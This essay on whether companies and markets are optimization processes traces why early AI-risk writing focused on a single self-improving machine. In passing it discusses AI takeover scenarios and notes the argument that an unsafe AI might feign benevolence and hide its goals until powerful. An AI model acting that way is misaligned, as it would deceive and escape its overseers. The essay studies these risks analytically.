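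The post ends with a list of conditions that together are enough for selection to build complex adaptations:

- There are things that replicate.
- They vary substantially in their characteristics.
- They vary substantially in how much they reproduce.
- The characteristics and the reproduction stay correlated.
- Offspring inherit the characteristics accurately over many generations.
- New births frequently replace a significant fraction of the population.
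- All of this remains true through many repetitions.

Companies vary and compete, but they don't copy themselves accurately and have had few generations. DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million bases, so a gene with a 3% advantage can spread over 768 generations, and another gene that depends on it can then spread too. Yudkowsky estimated that even if companies could copy themselves that accurately, they would have had ten generations at most.

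He granted that competition selects companies in a weaker sense, since incompetent ones go bankrupt and we see fewer of them. Stars are selected in that sense too. One that explodes soon after forming is less likely to be in the sky when we look, but this doesn't make later stars last longer, because nothing copies the surviving stars' features.

Yudkowsky then compared, in bits, how much human planning and bankruptcy contribute to a company's design. People think up complicated arrangements that would take a thousand bits to specify, while bankruptcy contributes "a handful of additional bits". If one company in 32 survives, for example, selection contributes 5 bits. At that rate, selection alone would need 200 rounds, with perfect inheritance between them, to supply a thousand bits.

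### Optimizing without evolving

This is a good argument against the idea that companies evolve as organisms do, but it doesn't show that they fail to optimize. Nothing in the definition of an optimization process requires replication, and Deep Blue, for example, did not replicate. The post attributes the missing bits to the people who design the company and work in it. It doesn't consider that an organization might contribute something by combining their work, a possibility Yudkowsky accepted for the nuclear power plant ten months later.

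A few bits can also matter a great deal. One reader of the post noted that selection can have important results without building anything complex. He imagined tiny machines that copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. If a single machine loses that circuit, its descendants will multiply without limit after one step of selection. The same could happen with companies. If only one in 32 is willing to cheat its customers, and cheating is the only way to stay in business, then 5 bits of selection will leave only companies that cheat.

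Another reader, apparently George Weinberg, pointed out that companies are likely to copy another company's successful idea, and that this doesn't require any company to reproduce or die. Yudkowsky's argument addresses this point least well. In the example of the four companies, if one of the two careless companies copies the careful ones' testing, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.75. That increase is two and a half times what one generation of selection with perfect inheritance produces.

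Price's equation can account for this through the correction term Yudkowsky mentioned, which is needed when a trait changes for reasons other than selection. In the example above, imperfect inheritance made that term negative and reduced the change from 0.1 to 0.05. Imitation of good ideas makes it positive. But this improvement comes from managers who notice what works, so it supports Yudkowsky's view that human intelligence does most of the designing. Imitation counts against him only if he meant that improvements cannot accumulate across companies.

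A third reader, John, questioned how often companies copy good ideas. He replied that W. Edwards Deming and others had tried from the 1930s to the mid-1980s to introduce statistical quality control into American manufacturing, but that few companies had adopted it, even after the United States established a national quality award in 1987. The reader who had brought up imitation then suggested replacing "is likely to be" copied with "conceivably could be". I think this concedes too much. The slow spread of one demanding method shows that imitation is unreliable, but selection among companies is also slow and unreliable, and imitation only has to do better than selection.

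Yudkowsky returned to companies within days, in *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You*. The energy company Enron evaluated its employees every year, fired the bottom 10% and gave large raises and bonuses to the top performers. He drew on a blog that compared this to breeding hens. Breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs can favour bullies that get ahead by pecking the others. When researchers instead bred from the best *groups* of hens, average survival rose from 160 to 348 days in six generations, and egg mass per bird rose from 5.3 to 13.3 kg. On this account, Enron had selected for aggressive and dishonest traders whose individual results looked good, while real productivity fell.

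The post's other lesson was that such selection is weak. Removing the bottom tenth each year supplies about 0.15 bits a year, or 1.5 bits in a decade, even if the ranking is accurate. One reader doubted that evolution explained anything here. He thought Enron had simply chosen bad incentives, and its traders did what paid. This seems right. Traders who know the criterion can work out how to satisfy it this year, without waiting for anyone to be fired. A company can therefore optimize strongly for whatever it measures, even though selection among its staff is weak.

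### The 2011 discussion of markets

A January 2011 LessWrong thread, *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?*, raised the question directly. The opening post said most people on the site seemed to agree that human intelligence and evolution are optimization processes and that there may be others. The poster was inclined to add that the whole space is probably much larger than those two, but wasn't comfortable calling this a consensus. That a regular reader needed to ask about markets suggests the early texts had not put them on a par with evolution and minds.

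The opening post gave two reasons why markets might not count as a separate optimization process. Competition between companies might be survival of the fittest, which would make markets a case of evolution, or markets might only organize the optimizing that human intelligence does. In reply to both, the post noted that one optimization process can use another at a lower level and still be distinct from it. It tentatively suggested that a separate process should be able to run without the other, and that an idealized market might be able to run on agents much simpler than humans.

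One respondent linked to Yudkowsky's 2007 post as a counterpoint. The most careful respondent agreed that markets are not a special case of evolution, since evolutionary theory is about things that replicate and economics is about agents that trade. This respondent rejected the test of independence, because a market needs participants with something like preferences and budgets, but still counted markets as optimization processes. The reason was that the system as a whole produces highly non-random results that aren't a simple property of any one participant.

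To support this, the commenter cited the welfare theorems of economics. Under certain assumptions, including perfect information and consistent preferences, trade leads to a Pareto-optimal result, in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. The commenter called these assumptions "ludicrously unrealistic" for human markets and used the theorems only to illustrate that market forces do something of interest.

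Measuring the result in bits raises a further problem, because the formula for optimization power requires a ranking of all the outcomes and Pareto optimality doesn't provide one. If everyone always wants more, giving everything to one person is Pareto-optimal, and so is an equal division among people with identical tastes, but the criterion doesn't rank either above the other. Adding up money values, as with the concert tickets, does rank them, but it gives more weight to people with more money.

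Other replies used looser standards. One counted any mechanism that solves problems and learns from the past, which would include markets. Tim Tyler said the whole world is an optimization process, and gave water flowing downhill as an example. If he is right, we learn almost nothing from calling a market an optimizer.

A commenter tried to exclude the water by requiring "retargetability". If the environment changes, natural selection will take a population in a new direction by the same mechanism. If a rational agent is trained to have different tastes, it will choose different actions. It is harder to imagine giving water a new meaning of "downhill". The commenter allowed that iron balls rolling on a table might qualify if someone could adjust magnets underneath to change where they ended up. Tyler answered that water can find the low point of any surface someone builds, and that the commenter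 had invented the requirement, which had no support in the literature on optimization.

Tyler was right that the requirement isn't part of the usual definition. It is still a useful test, because it separates a process that can serve many orderings from one that always does the same thing. Markets pass it easily. If people give up smoking and start drinking coffee, the price of tobacco falls, the price of coffee rises, and farmers who can grow either will switch to coffee, so the same mechanism serves a new target.

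Participants in the thread didn't settle the question. One noticed that people were applying several criteria and suggested that they stop using the term "optimization process" and say what they meant. Another pointed to existing work, including papers by Eric Baum that apply market ideas to AI and the essay *Comparative Ecology*, which compares computer markets with the human economy and biological evolution. Anyone at the institute could therefore have drawn on the comparison.

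### How prices optimize

The economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* is the classic account of how a market can optimize without a planner, or, in the terms used here, of a distributed optimizer. Hayek's example is a shortage of tin. Most people who use tin don't need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. The price rises, so they use less tin or switch to something else. This raises the demand for the substitutes, whose users adjust in turn. Thousands of people change their behaviour in roughly the right way, though none of them knows the whole situation.

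Calculus makes the claim more exact. Suppose a mill turns grain into flour and a bakery turns flour into bread. A loaf brings in $0.25 after all costs except flour. One more sack of flour would let the bakery make 40 more loaves, so it is worth $10 to the baker. If a sack costs less than that, the baker buys more. Each further sack adds fewer loaves as the ovens fill up, and the baker stops buying when the price of a sack equals the value it adds.

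The miller reasons in the same way. If one more tonne of grain yields 30 more sacks of flour at $10 each, the tonne is worth $300, ignoring the cost of milling. The miller doesn't need to know anything about ovens or loaves, because the price of flour already reflects them. The tonne is also worth $300 in bread, since it leads to 1,200 more loaves at $0.25 each.

A derivative is the rate at which an output changes when an input changes slightly. The bakery's derivative is 40 loaves per sack and the mill's is 30 sacks per tonne. By the chain rule of calculus, the derivative for the two steps together is their product, 1,200 loaves per tonne. Writers on LessWrong later noticed that backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, does the same calculation. It works backward from the final output, multiplying derivatives to find how much each internal quantity affects the result.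 In a supply chain, each company does one of the multiplications when it decides what to pay.

This doesn't make a market a neural network, because the match holds only when markets are in equilibrium and no company is big enough to affect prices. While prices are still changing, companies use local knowledge to move in a direction that improves their profits, and the result no longer follows backpropagation exactly. The derivatives also don't optimize anything by themselves. A neural network needs a separate step that uses them to adjust its settings, and in a market that step happens when the miller sees that grain costs less than $300 and orders more.

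Inside a company, departments seldom trade with one another at competitive prices, so managers give each of them a target, such as the number of units sold, which may be a poor guide to the company's total profit. Companies also do some central planning by computer. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* observes that companies, particularly technology companies, routinely solve logistics problems with millions of variables. A program that schedules a fleet of trucks needs an explicit objective, such as the lowest total fuel cost, so an observer can read its preference ordering from the code.

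## Why did the risk analysis settle on a single machine?

The main reason given in the institute's texts is recursive self-improvement. People and companies improve what they make, but Yudkowsky thought that they don't change the human brain, which produces most of the improvements. An AI that rewrote its own code would not have this limit. This is a good reason to treat a self-improving AI differently from an ordinary company, but most of the argument applies equally to a group of AIs. The institute was also planning to build a single mind about three years before Yudkowsky started writing about optimization processes.

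### The protected level

Yudkowsky made the argument in a June 2008 essay, "Optimization and the Singularity", later retitled *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. He called an optimizer's structure the meta level and its products the object level. In biology before humans, the meta level consists of mutation, recombination and selection, and the object level includes cats and butterflies. A cat's anatomy is far more complicated than the rules of selection.

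A cat's brain optimizes too, but what the cat learns is lost when it dies. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither could work out how to make the other's structure. Brains began to seriously rival evolution at optimizing only with humans, who make a huge range of things and pass on skills through language and writing, so their inventions can grow more complex over time.

In both cases the products rarely change the optimizer. Genes build wings and eyes, but they hardly ever alter how selection works. The exceptions include cells, DNA and sexual recombination, and biologists divide the history of life by when these appeared. Yudkowsky pointed out that these are simple ideas, and that a good programmer would think of shuffling groups of genes, or of storing information separately from the moving parts, within ten minutes of starting to design such a system. These changes had large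 effects because selection had begun by accident and was very inefficient.

He compared the brain to an interpreter, a computer program that carries out the instructions in other programs. Those programs can become more elaborate while the interpreter stays the same. Similarly, science builds on earlier science without changing the brain. Even the inventor of Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, could not rewrite their own brain to follow it.

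Every part of a self-improving AI that does any optimizing would be open to improvement. The fixed layer beneath it, at first the computer's machine code and later only the laws of physics, does no optimizing.

Yudkowsky described the consequence as folding a graph in on itself. The essay has no equation, but a simple one shows the idea. Let I be the total optimization that has gone into some line of work so far, and let f(I) be the quality of the resulting products. With a protected level, I grows at a constant rate. If the products themselves do the optimizing, I grows at a rate that depends on their quality:

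dI/dt = f(I)

Suppose I starts at 1 and the constant rate is 1. If quality equals the optimization put in, so that f(I) = I, a protected process reaches a quality of 11 after ten units of time, while the folded process reaches e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If quality grows only as the square root of I, the protected process reaches 3.3 and the folded one reaches 6. Folding the graph raises quality in both cases, but it leads to an explosion only if the returns don't diminish too quickly.

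Yudkowsky considered the objection that each equal step of improvement might take exponentially more rewriting. He replied that natural selection had exerted roughly constant power on our ancestors and did not seem to have needed exponentially more time for each step toward human intelligence. This is weak evidence, because nobody can measure whether two steps in intelligence are equal. Natural selection also acts on brains from outside, and a mind redesigning itself might face different obstacles. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his analogies were "at best good for qualitative predictions".

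An AI too weak to understand its own design gains nothing from access to it, so the argument also implies a threshold. Yudkowsky (2006) compared this threshold to the one in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The team piled up material slowly, but the reaction could sustain itself only once they had added the 57th layer. If each improvement to an AI triggers 0.9994 others on average, one improvement starts a chain of about 1,700 before dying out, but if the average is 1.0006, the expected number has no limit.

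### Which steps need a single system?

The argument has six steps if we include one that appears in the 2006 chapter but not in the 2008 essay.

| Step | Does it need one bounded system? |
|---|---|
| An optimizer's structure differs from its products. | No |
| An optimizer shapes the world when its abilities are general and its results accumulate. | No |
| The structure of past optimizers stayed almost fixed. | No, but it needs a boundary around the human brain |
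| An AI could rewrite everything that does its optimizing. | No, several AIs could rewrite one another |
| Past a threshold, each improvement leads to more than one other. | No |
| The first optimizer past the threshold decides what happens to everyone. | It needs one winner, which Yudkowsky took to be one AI |

Natural selection satisfies the first two steps, and it has no boundary. The human case requires many people. Without language and writing, a person's discoveries would disappear at death, as a cat's do, so the optimizer that came to rival evolution was a population with a shared culture.

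Yudkowsky nevertheless counted only the brain as the structure when he asked what had stayed fixed. The brain has changed little in ten thousand years, but a structure that also includes the ways people work together has changed many times, and some of the changes, such as printing and universities, made later ones easier. Yudkowsky replied in the essay that writing and science "do not rival the brain itself in complexity". But complexity is a poor test, because by his own account sexual recombination is far simpler than a cat and still began a new epoch in the history of life.

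He also noted that the best rationality training can't turn an arbitrary person into Einstein, although only minor genetic differences separate the two. This is good evidence that brains matter, but it compares individuals, so it can't show how much an organization adds to the people in it.

The step about rewriting code excludes ordinary companies, because their employees can't redesign their own brains, but it doesn't exclude groups of machines. Suppose ten AIs can each read and edit the code of the other nine but not their own. None of them improves itself, yet the group can rewrite every part of itself that does any optimizing. The equation above works just as well if I is the total for all ten.

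The remaining claim is that the first optimizer past the threshold decides the outcome. Yudkowsky called this a first-mover effect in the 2006 chapter, and his most certain example was *Homo sapiens*. Our ancestors were only slightly ahead of the chimpanzees' ancestors, but humans ended up with all the technology. This first mover was a species whose members competed and often fought, so the example supports the claim that a small lead can be decisive, but not that the leader must be one individual.

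Speed makes a single AI plausible here. If an AI thinks a million times faster than a person, one week gives it more than 19,000 years of thinking. In the chapter, Yudkowsky imagined it using that week to obtain molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom and can copy itself, so a rival project a few months behind would be too late.

How much an AI needs from the outside world also matters. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions from December 2008, Yudkowsky held that a well-designed mind would need far less data and computing than a human. A small group of programmers could teach it, and later it could learn from a large store of electronic data. Past a certain point, its improvements would cascade until it came close to the limits of its hardware. One reader correctly objected in the comments that the ability to improve oneself doesn't necessarily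 lead to a cascade, as the square-root example shows.

Another comment, addressed to Hanson, called the scenario "a local foom" ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff). It added that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is not unheard of. The word "local" limits the claim about self-improvement to one machine. Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky about this, because he expected the gains to spread through the economy.

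### "Necessary and sufficient"

The same question applies to Yudkowsky's claim in *Optimization* that the notion of a powerful optimization process is "necessary and sufficient" for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity. He thought it was necessary because an AI that can barely steer events can't do much harm or good.

Taken alone, the claim doesn't exclude distributed optimizers. The evolution of antibiotic resistance is an example. Selection acts on bacteria in millions of patients and farm animals at once, and it reliably produces resistant strains that would otherwise be very improbable. The harm is global, though no mind plans it. The restriction to one machine comes from the words "an Artificial Intelligence", which limit the subject to a single system before the concept of optimization power is applied.

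The claim of necessity also becomes ambiguous when there is more than one system. Suppose a thousand trading programs, none with much influence, together buy up a region's grain and cause a famine. If we examine them one at a time, we won't find a powerful optimization process, and we might conclude there is no danger. Yudkowsky's claim still holds if we treat the thousand programs as one process, but then we have to know which groups to look for.

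In the same post, Yudkowsky moved between "process" and "mind" without explaining the change. He wrote that powerful optimization processes need not all have the same preference ordering, and in the next sentence that "some possible minds" will steer the future somewhere bad. He also wrote that judging choices under uncertainty requires a utility function "for the mind", not just a preference ranking "for the optimization process". So even in 2008, he tended to reserve utility functions, the more demanding mathematics, for minds.

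### From "process" to "agent"

The focus on a single mind is older than the general concept of optimization power. Yudkowsky began the abstract of *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 with the goal of creating a mind at least equal to a human one, and then asked "whether the creation of this mind will benefit the world". The institute adopted the broad concept in about 2004 to describe a machine it was already writing about, and by 2012 its researchers were using narrower terms for the same machine, so in one respect its account of danger didn't narrow.

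Yudkowsky used the broad concept at the start of the 2006 chapter to warn against imagining AIs as people and to show why the whole space of optimization processes makes prediction hard. He then argued that prediction is easier when designing a single system, and gave the example of a bridge. Engineers don't need to know whether an arbitrary structure will carry 30-ton vehicles. They only need to design one bridge that will.

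By 2010, the institute's summary of its case no longer used the general term "optimization process". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* refers instead to AIs, utility functions and "an agent's motivations". Yudkowsky and colleagues may simply have preferred familiar words for a short introduction, but the paper's main ideas also depend on having an agent.

One of these ideas is that designers can't guarantee what an agent will achieve, but may be able to guarantee what it is trying to do. We can't tell from inspecting Deep Blue that it will beat Kasparov, but we might see that it searches for winning positions. Because computer chips are almost perfectly predictable, the guarantee might also cover how the agent rewrites itself. That would matter for an AI that had to make a million changes to its code without a single catastrophic one.

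The paper illustrated the stability of goals with Gandhi, who did not want to kill people. If someone had offered him a pill that he knew would make him want to kill, he would probably have refused it. Similarly, an AI that can foresee the effects of changing itself should usually keep its present goals. Natural selection could not refuse such a pill, because it foresees nothing. The paper also warned that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it became powerful. Natural selection could not do this either, because pretending requires a model of the people watching.

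The change of wording therefore added predictions. An agent can protect and hide its goals, but the definition of an optimization process doesn't imply that it can do either.

In their 2012 survey of the evidence for an intelligence explosion, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon added the word "agent" to the institute's definition of intelligence. They kept Yudkowsky's division by resources, but described the result as an agent's capacity to optimize the world efficiently, across many domains, according to its own preferences. They took the word at least partly from Legg and Hutter's definition, which was their starting point, and may not have meant to exclude anything by it.

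Another institute paper, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* by Muehlhauser and Helm, described one self-improving AI that becomes too powerful for humans to stop. It then discussed the proposal to program the AI's goal system to want what we want before the AI escapes our control. By this point the danger and the remedy fitted together closely, because both required a system with goals that someone can program.

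The same vocabulary was in use outside the institute. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that an *agent* could combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. He also knew the broader term "optimization process", which he used "more neutrally" for a system so alien that it would have nothing like beliefs or desires.

Bostrom's clearest predictions concern a singleton, which in this paper means a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals. It would have reason to improve its technology and acquire resources without limit, whether its final goal was to make paperclips or count grains of sand. He warned that if other powerful agents might exist, strategic considerations complicate these predictions in ways nobody yet fully understood.

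He also imagined software agents that swap memories, download skills and redesign themselves so freely that a population of them is more like a "functional soup" than a society of persons. He suggested that, for some purposes, it might be better to distinguish parts of the soup by their final goals than by their bodies or memories. Such a population no longer has clear boundaries between agents and is close to a distributed optimizer.

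The preference for a single mind lasted until at least 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defined a superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as "a mind much more capable than any human" at almost every kind of prediction and steering. Their warning mentions companies, but as the builders of the dangerous mind.

### What explains the focus?

The texts directly support two explanations, the self-improvement argument and the aim of building a safe AI. Two other explanations require more inference. One is expected-utility theory, which evaluates a choice by averaging the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The other is the founders' background in programming and transhumanism, the movement that hopes to improve human abilities through technology.

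Yudkowsky linked self-improvement to a single machine most openly in the 2006 chapter's discussion of strategy. He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were the most likely case, although he couldn't calculate how likely. The first AI would have to be Friendly if such jumps happened, but otherwise people should be able to switch to making most AIs Friendly. He argued that preparing for a sharp jump would be useful in either case, but that a strategy designed for slow-growing AIs could fail catastrophically if one AI suddenly pulled ahead.

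Focusing on a single machine was therefore partly a decision about which possibility to prepare for, and Yudkowsky could make it without being sure that there would be only one powerful AI. But the alternative he considered was a world with many AIs, and he did not extend the argument to companies or markets.

The 2010 paper provides a partial test of whether self-improvement explains the focus on one machine. If it does, the analysis should broaden for technologies less likely to make a sudden jump, and it does broaden for brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular people's brains. Yudkowsky and colleagues recommended that evolutionary theorists look for ways to prevent dangerous evolutionary dynamics among emulations, and that social scientists study legal and social frameworks for them. They also recommended work on international cooperation, because the winner of an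 AI arms race might be the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed.

This test doesn't show whether the explanation is self-improvement or the aim of building an AI. An emulation already has a human being's motivations, so its makers don't have to write its goals from scratch. We would therefore expect emulations to be treated differently under either explanation.

The aim itself is well documented. In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that building a superintelligence first would be pointless without "a nice task for that optimization process to carry out". A programmer can write such a task into an AI but not into a market, which has no goal system to edit. In the 2006 chapter he compared strategies that one group could carry out with those that needed most of the world to cooperate, and judged it vastly easier to raise a hundred million dollars than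 to achieve a global political change. The 2010 paper added that a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce.

In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record of a discussion with the grant-making organization, Yudkowsky said that civilization didn't seem to be handling the problem of Friendly AI on its own, so the mission was "just go do it". Comparing companies with AI had already been accused, in 2011, of diverting effort from that problem.

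These passages show why the institute concentrated on designing one AI, but not that this aim also determined what it considered dangerous. A group could believe that many optimizers threaten humanity and still work on the one it knew how to influence. Bostrom wasn't trying to build an AI, yet his paper also concentrated on single agents, which suggests that the aim can't be the whole explanation. But he quoted and cited Yudkowsky, so his view isn't independent evidence. Better evidence would come from someone who accepted the argument for a sudden takeoff, had no plan to build an AI and had not read the institute's work.

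Expected-utility theory clearly influenced the *form* of the account. A utility function gives an exact meaning to having one set of goals and, in the argument about Gandhi's pill, explains why an AI would keep those goals. The theory is also easiest to apply to an agent without rivals. With several powerful agents, the best choice for each depends on what the others do, the complication Bostrom left open.

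But the theory doesn't require the agent to be a machine, or even an individual. Economists routinely model a company as maximizing its profit, though real companies may not be coherent enough for this to be more than a convenient approximation. The theory therefore helps to explain why "agent" replaced "process", but not why the agent had to be one AI. If the theory was an independent cause of that choice, early drafts should show the institute rejecting groups because their preferences were inconsistent. Yudkowsky's objection in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* was about inaccurate copying and didn't mention consistent preferences.

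The texts clearly show a programmer's habits. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky advised readers to "think like a programmer" about natural selection, and he called the brain a protected interpreter. A program has a definite boundary and source code that someone can edit, so it is natural to imagine improvement as one system rewriting itself. The influence of transhumanism is clearest in the choice Yudkowsky said he faced at the start of his career, between enhancing human intelligence and creating AI. Both options treated a mind as the thing to improve, and he chose AI mainly because he didn't expect enhancement to arrive in time.

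However, none of these passages shows that such habits caused the focus on a single machine. Other people in the same circles reached different conclusions. Metzger thought companies evolve, and Hanson expected progress to be spread more widely. A shared background may have made the single-machine account easier to imagine, but people with that background could still reject it.

Letters, drafts or minutes from about 2000 to 2004 would help most, because the institute had its plan for a single mind before it had the general concept. If its members discussed dangers from companies or groups of AIs and dismissed them as too slow, that would favour the self-improvement argument. If they dismissed these dangers because nobody could program companies or groups of AIs to be Friendly, the aim of building an AI would be the better explanation. If nobody raised the possibility, background and habit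 would deserve more weight than the published texts alone can justify.

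## Do companies and markets have goals in the sense the danger argument needs?

Many companies pursue goals steadily enough to harm people on a large scale, but few if any do so as single-mindedly as the machine in the institute's account of danger. Markets are further from having goals, because nobody decides what a market as a whole should aim at. LessWrong readers argued about companies in 2011, and a later dispute about markets raised the question of whether any group of sufficiently capable agents would start to act as a single agent.

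### The 2011 debate about companies

*The UFAI among us*, a LessWrong post from February 2011, compared corporations to unfriendly AI (UFAI), meaning AI whose goals conflict with human welfare. The poster had been thinking about designs for an AI that would use humans as components, each doing part of a task, and remarked that most readers probably belonged to one already: "We call them corporations." The poster considered them poor designs because they pass instructions down the hierarchy well but information up it badly, and are even worse at combining faint clues that many employees have each noticed.

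The poster's best argument was that a company can pursue goals its employees don't hold. Suppose Joe works for Apple. He wants more money for himself, and he thinks Amnesty International deserves money more than Apple does. If employees ran the company according to their own wishes, Apple would give its money to Joe and to Amnesty. Instead, it tries to make money for itself. Joe's goal of making money for himself has become a goal of making money for the company, a change he would never have made on purpose.

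Readers had simpler explanations. "Apple" may just be another name for the shareholders, who own the company and to whom its directors owe a legal duty. Some employees do redirect the money to themselves, as high executive pay suggests. And people set companies up to make money because they want wages and dividends, so if the founders had wanted something else, such as cheese, the company would pursue that instead.

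These replies explain where the goal came from, but the danger argument doesn't depend on that, because an AI would get its goals from its builders too. It matters more whether the goal still guides behavior when particular people object to it, and in companies it often does. In 1985 Apple's board sided against Steve Jobs, a co-founder, and he left, which could not have happened if Apple's goals had simply been his.

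The poster also claimed that companies have developed values like ours, such as loyalty, status, independence and power. A reader replied that companies merge, which people cannot do, and that they don't give one another money without expecting something back. Another reader thought that status, alliances and resources were not distinctively human. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire resources and preserve itself, and this reader saw such drives in nearly every organization. If that is right, companies already show some of the behaviour the institute predicted for AIs.

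The main objection was that companies "cannot FOOM", or take off suddenly, the way a programmed AI might, so their power stays limited and other companies, governments and consumers hold them in check. Someone in the thread also remarked that monopolies have come closest to being an exception and tend to be among the least friendly companies.

One participant doubted that companies are so different. They argued that a present-day company sent back to the 1950s, with 1950s technology but modern methods, would soon outcompete its rivals, and that a company that improves its own ways of improving every ten years is doing so fast. Others answered that "foom" implies something much quicker, and that pressures within a company slow its improvement. The time-travel example is also weak because a takeoff is dangerous when one project leaves the others behind, and the example only compares a company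 with competitors from the past. A company that became 2% more productive each year would be about 2.7 times as productive after fifty years, which is plenty to beat those competitors, but its present competitors will have improved as well, largely by using the same methods.

One commenter raised a different sort of objection. He found it "quite amusing" that people "of a certain political bent" called corporations superintelligences, and he thought they were diverting effort from a badly neglected global risk to a cause that millions of people were already working on. He added that they never seemed to apply the idea to organizations they disliked less, such as governments and religions. Some copies of the thread omit the names, but the commenter was almost certainly Yudkowsky, because someone who replied disputed "Eliezer's implicit assertion".

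His point about neglect may well have been right, but it concerns where an extra hour of work does the most good, and it would hold even if every company were a powerful optimizer with harmful goals. The charge of selectivity doesn't fit everyone in the thread. The person Yudkowsky was replying to had asked about governments and religions, and another participant, who was planning an article called "Religions as UFAI", thought the comparison with religions went deeper. Even people who apply an idea selectively can be right about the cases they choose.

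The reader who named Yudkowsky made the more relevant point, that a corporation is "a great example of a non-biological, non-software optimization process". The optimization process is the institute's own concept, and Yudkowsky's comment didn't address whether companies fit it.

Other critics thought the comparison applied too broadly. One asked whether the Singularity Institute, as a nonprofit corporation, was an unfriendly AI (UFAI). Another said that the term would mean nothing if it covered any human group, including the pyramid builders of ancient Egypt. The poster admitted to choosing "UFAI" more for its emotional impact than for its accuracy. A participant in *The UFAI among us* quoted the science-fiction writer Charles Stross as offering a similar view, though Stross went further than the post, describing a world "structured for the benefit of non-human entities with non-human goals".

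### Property by property

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* is a later and more systematic reply. Arbital was an explanatory website, and Yudkowsky wrote much of its material on AI. The page compares companies with an advanced AI on the properties that would make the AI dangerous. Some of the differences it lists show that companies are weaker than such an AI, but only a few concern whether a company is an optimizer at all.

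Companies are superhuman at work that many people can divide among themselves. No single engineer at Boeing could design an airliner as good as the company can. But some work can't be divided this way. If a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at Go in 2010, it could have entered its strongest player, but that player's colleagues could have added little, and the world champion would probably have won. Garry Kasparov likewise won a chess game against "the World", a large crowd of players who chose their moves together.

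A calculation shows why extra people help so little with strategy. Suppose the quality of one person's best plan averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10, so that about two-thirds of people produce plans between 90 and 110. If ten people each propose a plan, the best one averages about 115. With a hundred people it averages about 125, and adding another 900 people raises it by only seven points, to about 132. Even this assumes that people's mistakes are independent and that the managers can recognize the best plan.

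AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, reached much the same conclusion using three categories from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Companies come closest to "collective" superintelligence, although Bostrom reserved that term for systems far more powerful than any present group. They lack "speed" superintelligence, since no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute. They also lack "quality" superintelligence, since ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity. A commenter on the article saw no reason why clever enough organization could not overcome both limits by making many ordinary minds work like parts of a greater one, though no company has come close to this.

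A company can do many things at once, but it cannot work through a single problem faster than its employees can. This makes companies slow to react, which gives governments and competitors time to respond.

**Efficiency.** An outsider can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following. According to Arbital, companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. Few companies run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on future events and the odds combine what they know. This may be because the results would embarrass overconfident managers. A company's share price is much harder to improve on than its decisions, and the price often drops right after a foolish decision.

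This shows that companies are not optimal, but neither is the Corolla. The criticism in fact assumes that the company has a goal, because nobody could call another strategy better without knowing what the strategy was supposed to achieve.

**Staff with interests of their own.** Executives may turn down a profitable plan because they fear going to prison. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the company would gain, but the people who had taken the legal risk would receive only part of the benefit. Arbital concedes that tobacco companies and others have sometimes behaved psychopathically toward outsiders. Even so, their employees would object to a plan that turned them into paperclips. (The paperclip maximizer is the stock example of an AI with an innocent-sounding goal that destroys everything in pursuit of it.)

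Of the differences on the page, this one bears most directly on whether a company counts as one optimizer. It is also a safeguard, though an uneven one, because employees have strong reasons to resist a plan that would kill them but weaker reasons to resist harm to strangers or harm that arrives after they retire. A company can also replace an employee who refuses.

A company operates among other companies of equal size, larger alliances, governments, trading partners and the public, all made up of people who think at the same speed as its own staff. These groups restrain it from outside, so if its rivals and regulators disappeared overnight, the company would become much more dangerous without changing internally.

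### Which of these does harm require?

The answer depends on which harm the argument is about. The tobacco companies sold cigarettes to hundreds of millions of people, which required a product, a steady aim of selling more of it, and enough influence to delay regulation. An optimizer could overpower everyone on earth only if it were stronger than everyone who might resist. In the table below, the column about companies follows Arbital's comparison, and the other two are inferences from it.

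| Property | Do companies have it? | Needed for harm on the scale of tobacco? | Needed to overpower everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman ability at work that divides | Yes | It helps | Yes |
| Superhuman strategy | No | No | Probably |
| Thinking faster than people | No | No | It helps |
| Rapid self-improvement | No | No | Probably, if the optimizer starts out weak |
| Parts that all serve one goal | Partly | Partly | Yes, or nearly |
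| No rivals of equal strength | Rarely | No | Yes |

So the comparison supports Arbital's conclusion that a company is not a small version of a paperclip maximizer. It gives no reason to think that companies are harmless, and Arbital doesn't claim they are. Arbital objects to using the analogy to argue that superintelligent AIs will be no more dangerous than companies. It also objects to using the analogy to argue that companies are "the real danger" without first showing that superintelligent AI is harmless or very unlikely, and calls this "derailing".

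That second complaint resembles Yudkowsky's 2011 comment. It is a fair objection to anyone who says that companies are dangerous *instead of* AIs, but not to someone who says that both are. It also leaves open whether a company satisfies the definition of an optimization process, because comparing the sizes of two dangers can't settle that.

Muehlhauser distinguished organizations from AI on different grounds. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, another LessWrong post, argued that organizations have a great deal of optimization power, and that they have preference functions, since economists routinely model them that way. The poster had made this argument to Muehlhauser, who replied that organizations are not versatile enough. They may be better than people at drilling for oil, but they aren't usually the best at composing novels or proving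 theorems. He added that their members' brains have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could fill a warehouse.

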